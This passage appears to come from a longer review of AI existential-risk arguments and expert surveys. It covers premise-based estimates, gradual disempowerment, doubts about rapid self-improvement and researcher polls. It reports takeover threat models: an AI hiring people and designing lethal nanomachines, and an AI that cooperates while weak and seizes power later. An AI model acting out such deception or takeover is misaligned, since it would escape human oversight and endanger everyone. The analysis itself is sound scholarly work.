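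An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of three bad events has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each event then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three happen is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5%. The correct numbers to multiply are 50% for the first event, 82% for the second given the first, and 89% for the third given the first two. They rise because each bad event is evidence that AI is hard to control.

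Yudkowsky lists two other errors: people forget that an outcome can come about in several ways, and they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages. Soares thinks this happened to Carlsmith. Giving every premise about 50% yields 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Soares saw the same effect in his own estimates, which were 77% for a three-premise version of the argument and 69% for the full one.

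He adds that one could just as easily make survival look unlikely. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), multiplying the probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, whereas some events do require several things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark just after winning the lottery. AI can disempower humanity only if it exists, it is hard to control, and people fail to control it. His own three-premise version also gave about 5%, though this is a weak check because he tried to make the two versions agree. In a Facebook discussion of the issue, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used this approach all the time.

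The bias is real, but it probably doesn't account for most of the gap between 5% and 69%. Replacing Carlsmith's numbers with Soares's for only premises 3 and 5 raises the result to 27%, and they have substantive reasons to differ on both. Carlsmith expects a frightening failure to provoke a strong response, as nuclear accidents did. Soares expects governments to waste any warning. He points out that they haven't even banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, though those experiments have few defenders and doubtful benefits.

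### Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky had earlier founded the Singularity Institute to hasten superintelligence, which he expected to solve many of the world's problems, according to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

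The book reasons from how AI systems are made instead of multiplying probabilities. Companies train these systems without designing their inner workings. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because it contained energy, but people then invented sweeteners that contain almost none. Training may similarly produce goals that match developers' wishes only under training conditions, and very few of the possible goals would be best served by keeping people alive. The book argues that a superintelligence would win any conflict with people, and that we can predict this without knowing how it would win, just as a beginner can predict losing to a chess program without knowing its moves.

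In his comments on Carlsmith, Soares suggests that an AI could, for example, design tiny machines that spread unnoticed into every person's blood and then kill everyone at once. He thinks the main obstacle is the quality of the thinking required, since an AI with an internet connection could earn money and hire people to do the physical work. He also expects such abilities to arrive suddenly, because 100,000 hours of work by trained engineers can achieve things that a million hours of work by six-year-olds can't. Carlsmith finds that comparison fairly convincing, but notes that new technologies usually start out poor. The first aeroplanes, for instance, flew only a few hundred feet. If dangerous AI develops as aeroplanes did, people should see failed takeover attempts before a successful one.

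Near-certainty of extinction requires that training almost always produces the wrong goals and that people get no chance to correct them. The comparison with evolution doesn't establish this, because nothing monitored people's goals for drift as they evolved. AI developers can look for drift and change the training, as Carlsmith points out.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, make two further objections. They call the book's claims speculative because nobody has observed an AI system improving itself autonomously, and argue that not understanding how a model works doesn't prove that it is dangerous. The first objection is now weaker. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March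 and August 2026. The second still holds, because if nobody can read a model's goals, nobody can be nearly certain that they are deadly, though developers can't be sure that they are safe either.

The book's claim also applies only if someone builds superintelligence, while Carlsmith's 5% is lowered by the chance that nobody builds powerful AI by 2070. Setting the first two premises to 100% makes the comparison fairer, although the systems Carlsmith considers needn't be superintelligent. This gives about 10% for Carlsmith and 81% for Soares.

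### Losing power gradually

Humanity could also lose power without an intelligence explosion or an attack by AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. If AI does the work, that dependence disappears.

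The process would reinforce itself. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that let AI decide. As people earn less, companies have less reason to make what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI companies can also spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion. All this could happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Carlsmith's calculation leaves out this kind of catastrophe, so doubts about his premises aren't reasons to think it less likely.

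Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or a basic income, but the economy increasingly serves other ends and they can't redirect it. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

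Economic hardship and existential catastrophe are then stages of one process, because people gradually lose the power to correct the hardship. In the simple economy with 100 tasks, compensating workers became cheaper as the number of machines grew. But workers' bargaining power would shrink at the same time, so they may be unable to force anyone to share the wealth by the time doing so costs almost nothing.

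This becomes permanent only if people fail to protect themselves while they still have power. They could now use their votes, their property and the courts to secure a share of AI's income. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies look after many of them well. Their example is only partly reassuring, because they live in societies that still need workers, and many of those workers expect to retire too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress might well stop if the public turned against it, or if companies ran out of customers who could pay.

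### The case against rapid self-improvement

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but denies that it would then improve itself at great speed. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs equally strong evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt:

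- Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One slow step can hold up everything else, which is also Aghion and colleagues' objection to explosive economic growth.
- Physical limits eventually stop growth. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
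- Large increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in ability. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has produced roughly linear improvement.

Fast growth can also end without warning. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026, but the actual population is a little over eight billion.

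Thorstad also found that Bostrom was wrong to assume that computers had improved at a steady rate with roughly constant effort, which would mean that each improvement made the next one easier. Chip makers needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up the same rate of improvement.

The newest evidence is less favourable to Thorstad. Economists summarise the race between better researchers and harder problems in a number, r. It is roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient provides twice as many AI researchers. In a simple version of the calculation:

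Length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 0.7, progress slows, with each doubling taking about 35% longer than the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the one before. In that last case, if the first doubling took four months, the first ten would take about 17 months, and progress would then be ten times as fast as at the start.

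Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. These estimates already account for ideas getting harder to find, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. But the estimates come from limited data on past progress, and r could fall as researchers use up the easier improvements. Thorstad similarly criticized Chalmers for relying on one early moment in computing.

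The calculation also assumes that researchers are the only input to research. If experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Training runs can take three months or more, which is hard to fit into a research cycle that keeps getting shorter. Chan and colleagues mention ways around this, such as repeatedly improving an existing model, but don't know how much progress these would allow.

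Thorstad also wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that showed exponential growth. METR has since published its time horizon measure, which has doubled every few months. Whether it measures intelligence is debatable, but an AI company cares more about how much research its systems can do.

Other philosophers have settled on a weaker claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* says in its abstract that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities quickly in ways that matter for safety. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote, argues that a weaker version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying as the strong one and much easier to defend. A reader objected that copies of one AI researcher are identical, while each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. The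 other co-author answered that the copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that hires ever more people has to accept weaker candidates. The reader replied that a company staffed entirely by copies of one person would still have that person's blind spots.

The extinction argument is harder to make without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. Showing that AI could hack banks or manipulate voters is therefore far from showing that it could permanently end human control.

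### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They expect its effects to unfold over decades, because companies must turn new methods into products, and people must then learn to use those products and reorganise their work. Where mistakes can kill, rules and caution slow this down further.

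Narayanan and Kapoor also separate an AI's intelligence from its power to affect the world, which depends on the access people give it. People can restrict that access, monitor what the system does and build in automatic cut-offs. None of these measures requires the AI to have perfect goals. They expect supervising AI in this way to make up a growing share of human work.

They apply the same reasoning to a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world to make more of them. A system that misunderstood instructions so badly would fail at much smaller jobs, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. This argument works well against a system that merely misunderstands what people want, but less well against one that understands perfectly and behaves well while it is weak, because the market would reward that system with more access. Carlsmith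 warns that such a system might cooperate long after its release, until it could gain more by seizing power.

Events up to late 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor on the wider economy, where unemployment has stayed low despite very rapid progress in AI. Slow adoption offers less protection inside AI companies, which can use a new system in their own research almost immediately. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Hospitals and banks could still be adopting AI cautiously while AI companies give much more capable systems wide access to the companies' own computers.

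## How likely researchers think extinction is

Carlsmith and Soares got their probabilities by working through an argument premise by premise. Most published estimates come instead from surveys, where people rarely have to defend their numbers. The median answers range from 1 in 30 million to about 50%, depending on who takes the survey, what counts as a catastrophe and how respondents must express a probability.

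In a 1972 poll, Michie asked computer scientists about the risk of intelligent machines ultimately taking over human affairs. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

### What AI researchers answer

Müller and Bostrom asked survey respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, respondents gave 13% to a bad outcome and 18% to an extremely bad one. The often-quoted figure of about one in three is the sum of these two.

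| Average answer | Philosophy of AI conference | AGI conferences | Greek AI association | Most-cited AI scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On balance bad | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% |
| Either | 35% | 36% | 19% | 21% |

Conference participants gave 115 of the 170 responses, so the pooled figure mostly reflects their views. The two groups of mainly technical researchers gave an answer closer to one in five, and thought an existential catastrophe much less likely than the conference groups did.

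AI Impacts asked everyone in its 2023 survey a similar question about HLMI. It also asked each respondent one of three questions about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
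| Extinction or disempowerment from advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from advances in AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The answer about losing control is too high to be consistent with the others. Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by advances in AI, so the first can't be more likely than the second. Different people answered the two questions, and those who read about a specific cause probably found the disaster easier to imagine.

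Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents nevertheless thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists saw at least a 5% chance of extremely good ones.

The median date researchers gave for HLMI moved much earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median probability was 5% in every AI Impacts survey from 2016 to 2023, and 2% in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues.

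The 2023 respondents also doubted some steps in the classic argument for extinction. The median respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, but only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI. Grace and colleagues listed 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. The median respondent considered only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less likely than not, and Carlsmith's argument depends on that trait.

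### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them have an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents must assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks people could use almost any answer to such a question to support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

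Dietterich objected to assuming HLMI, but only one of the four questions in the table does so. The medians for the other three were just as high or higher. His broader complaint about framing has more support. Respondents gave extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 9% when they had to divide 100% among good and bad possibilities. When the question mentioned only extinction or disempowerment from advances in AI, the average was 16%.

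Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts adds that the results disprove the claim, once common, that nobody who works in AI worries about it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, so committed worriers do not explain the 5% figure.

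Grace doesn't put much weight on the exact percentage either. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* quotes her calling the "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" much more telling. Her reading is sensible. The survey shows that concern is common in the field, but a government that needs to know whether the risk is 1% or 10% can't find out by asking people who have spent a few minutes on the question.

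### A tournament with four months of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute sought more carefully considered estimates through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in various risks. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

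| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

This question covers only extinction. The AI Impacts questions also include outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses power, so the same people would probably give higher answers to them.

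Individual answers differed much more than the medians did. Seven participants gave a probability of exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants exchanged millions of words over four months, but the AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. The AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, so the experts' odds were about eight times as high. A superforecaster who started at 0.38% would have reached 3% after learning a single fact that was eight times as likely to be true if AI was going to cause extinction as if it wasn't. Apparently neither side had an argument that the other found even that strong.

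Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They think participants more likely looked for support for what they already believed, because nobody would find out for decades who was right. As evidence, they note that participants who were very worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were. The explanation could apply equally to sceptics, whose forecasts for 2100 also couldn't be checked for decades.

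Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 of the tournament's questions that had known answers by mid-2025. This weakens the usual reason for trusting the superforecasters' lower estimate, which is their record of accuracy. It doesn't support the experts' higher estimate either, because forecasts of the next three years can't show who is better at predicting extinction.

### Percentages and odds

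The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they asked for percentages, the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, the organisers gave people from the same group examples of other probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". The median answers fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

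The answer for extinction from any cause was 750,000 times lower than before. Either format could have distorted people's answers. Someone asked for a percentage will probably choose a whole number, and the smallest above zero is 1%. The examples may lead people to think of lotteries and freak accidents. An answer of 1 in 15 million means that humanity is 50 times less likely to go extinct this century than one person is to die from lightning, and it's hard to see how anyone could know that.

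AI Impacts doubts that its respondents had such tiny probabilities in mind. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to give a whole percentage would have written 0% or 1%, so it is unclear why anyone would write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which is hard to interpret as "almost impossible". People who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those given by people who hadn't.

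These are good reasons to think that the researchers' 5% doesn't mean one in a million, but they don't rule out a smaller effect from the question's format. AI experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities than the public, and many had settled views before being asked, so the format may affect them less. But if changing it lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their median would fall from 3% to about 0.03% (1 in 3,300), far below even the superforecasters' 0.38%.

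### Why only 3% name it as their main worry

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

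O’Donovan and colleagues present the result as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets in the media and in policy. They criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as specially able to predict the future and for not letting them describe the risks in their own way.

A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about misinformation. Misinformation is already happening, so the researcher may consider it nearly certain to do harm and may be able to do something about it. Similarly, a parent may worry more about a child's poor marks than about a fatal car accident without thinking that the marks matter more than the child's life.

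The AI Impacts survey found the same pattern. Its 2023 respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A scenario in which powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reduce people's role in making decisions ranked near the bottom. The group's median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

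The 3% also depends on how the team drew its categories. A further 4.0% of answers were about keeping AI under human control or in line with human values, and 1.0% were about people losing their power to act. Some of these respondents may have had a catastrophe in mind. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because of such answers. She still concludes that existential fears are a small part of what worries researchers, which is a fair description given that no category exceeded 11%.

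### People who already worry about AI

The highest estimates come from people who have chosen to work on the subject. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed their invitees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median chance of 25%, and a mean of 34%, that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose its power before 2100. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases.

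The same people gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, which the organisers defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to think the risk was higher, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

This group's median can't represent AI researchers in general, because people who think the risk is tiny seldom make a career of reducing it. The guest list may also have favoured one school of thought within AI safety.

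The figure was even higher at a public event at Harvard University, where the organisers asked the audience almost the same question about extinction or disempowerment that AI Impacts had used. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer before the event of between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, but the difference can't be due to that alone, because the organisers had added a condition that AI development would be unimpeded and AI had advanced a lot since 2023.

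Several researchers have recently given personal estimates just as high. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. It also cites a September 2026 news report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano warned this autumn of a possible AI takeover within a year, which is a different event from extinction.

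These are the views of individuals, and journalists are more likely to report alarming numbers. The statements also can't be averaged, since each has its own time limit and conditions. Williams's prediction, for example, can't be tested if governments slow AI down.

A researcher's estimate of AI risk can be several times higher for takeover than for extinction. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about a quarter of the time, and Shlegeris mostly agrees. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction.

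AI Impacts warns that its own results have the same problem. Its questions combine extinction with severe disempowerment, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Newspapers that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the survey found.

### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central part of Bostrom's argument. The least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas like this.

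Field's result suggests that some experts dismiss an argument they have never encountered. Alternatively, people who are already worried may read more about AI safety and so learn its vocabulary. The tournament is evidence against ignorance as the main explanation, because the superforecasters spent months hearing the case for concern and still gave a median estimate of 0.38%.

Researchers also have a more basic disagreement about what kind of AI will exist. In the University College London survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Arguments about what an ambitious superintelligence would do have little bearing on the forecasts of people who expect AI to remain a tool.

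### How much risk would faster growth justify?

AI researchers were divided in 2023 when AI Impacts asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) weighs economic growth against extinction risk to calculate when society should stop using AI. In his main example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Society can stop at any time and keep the income it has reached.

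The calculation needs a value for being alive. Jones sets the value of a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year, based on what Americans will pay to reduce small risks of death. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, the expected value after T years is

Value = e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

The first part is the chance that humanity is still alive, and the part in brackets is how good life is for the survivors. The last column of the table assumes instead that each doubling of income adds only half as much as the one before.

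| Years of using AI | Income, compared with today | Chance of extinction | Value if every doubling adds the same | Value if each doubling adds half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 1.6 times | 5% | 6.18 | 6.08 |
| 20 | 7.4 times | 18% | 6.55 | 5.62 |
| 40 | 55 times | 33% | 6.70 | 4.68 |
| 60 | 403 times | 45% | 6.59 | 3.84 |

If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction in exchange for incomes 55 times as high. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, society should stop using AI after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. Economists commonly use both assumptions, and nothing about AI itself determines which is right.

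Under the more cautious assumption, the value of a year of life is 6 today and never rises above 7, however rich people become. Even unlimited wealth would therefore justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. The AI researchers' median of 5% is below that limit and the safety leaders' 25% is above it, though the latter figure includes other causes and outcomes short of extinction.

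On the same assumption, a permanent 46% rise in income would be enough to justify a 5% risk of killing everyone. Many people would find that repugnant, and there are two good reasons to distrust the calculation. First, the value of 6 comes from choices about small risks to individuals, such as accepting higher pay for a dangerous job, and people may feel differently about a risk to everyone at once. Second, the calculation assumes that without AI, incomes would stay at today's level forever. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would raise them by 46% in about 19 years with no risk from AI, so the gain from using AI is reaching that income sooner.

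Jones found that people should accept considerably more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does. In the simple calculation, doubling everyone's remaining years at today's income would double the value of the future, which would justify a risk of up to 50%. Waiting for safer AI would then mainly harm people who are already old or ill and would die before life-extending treatments arrived.
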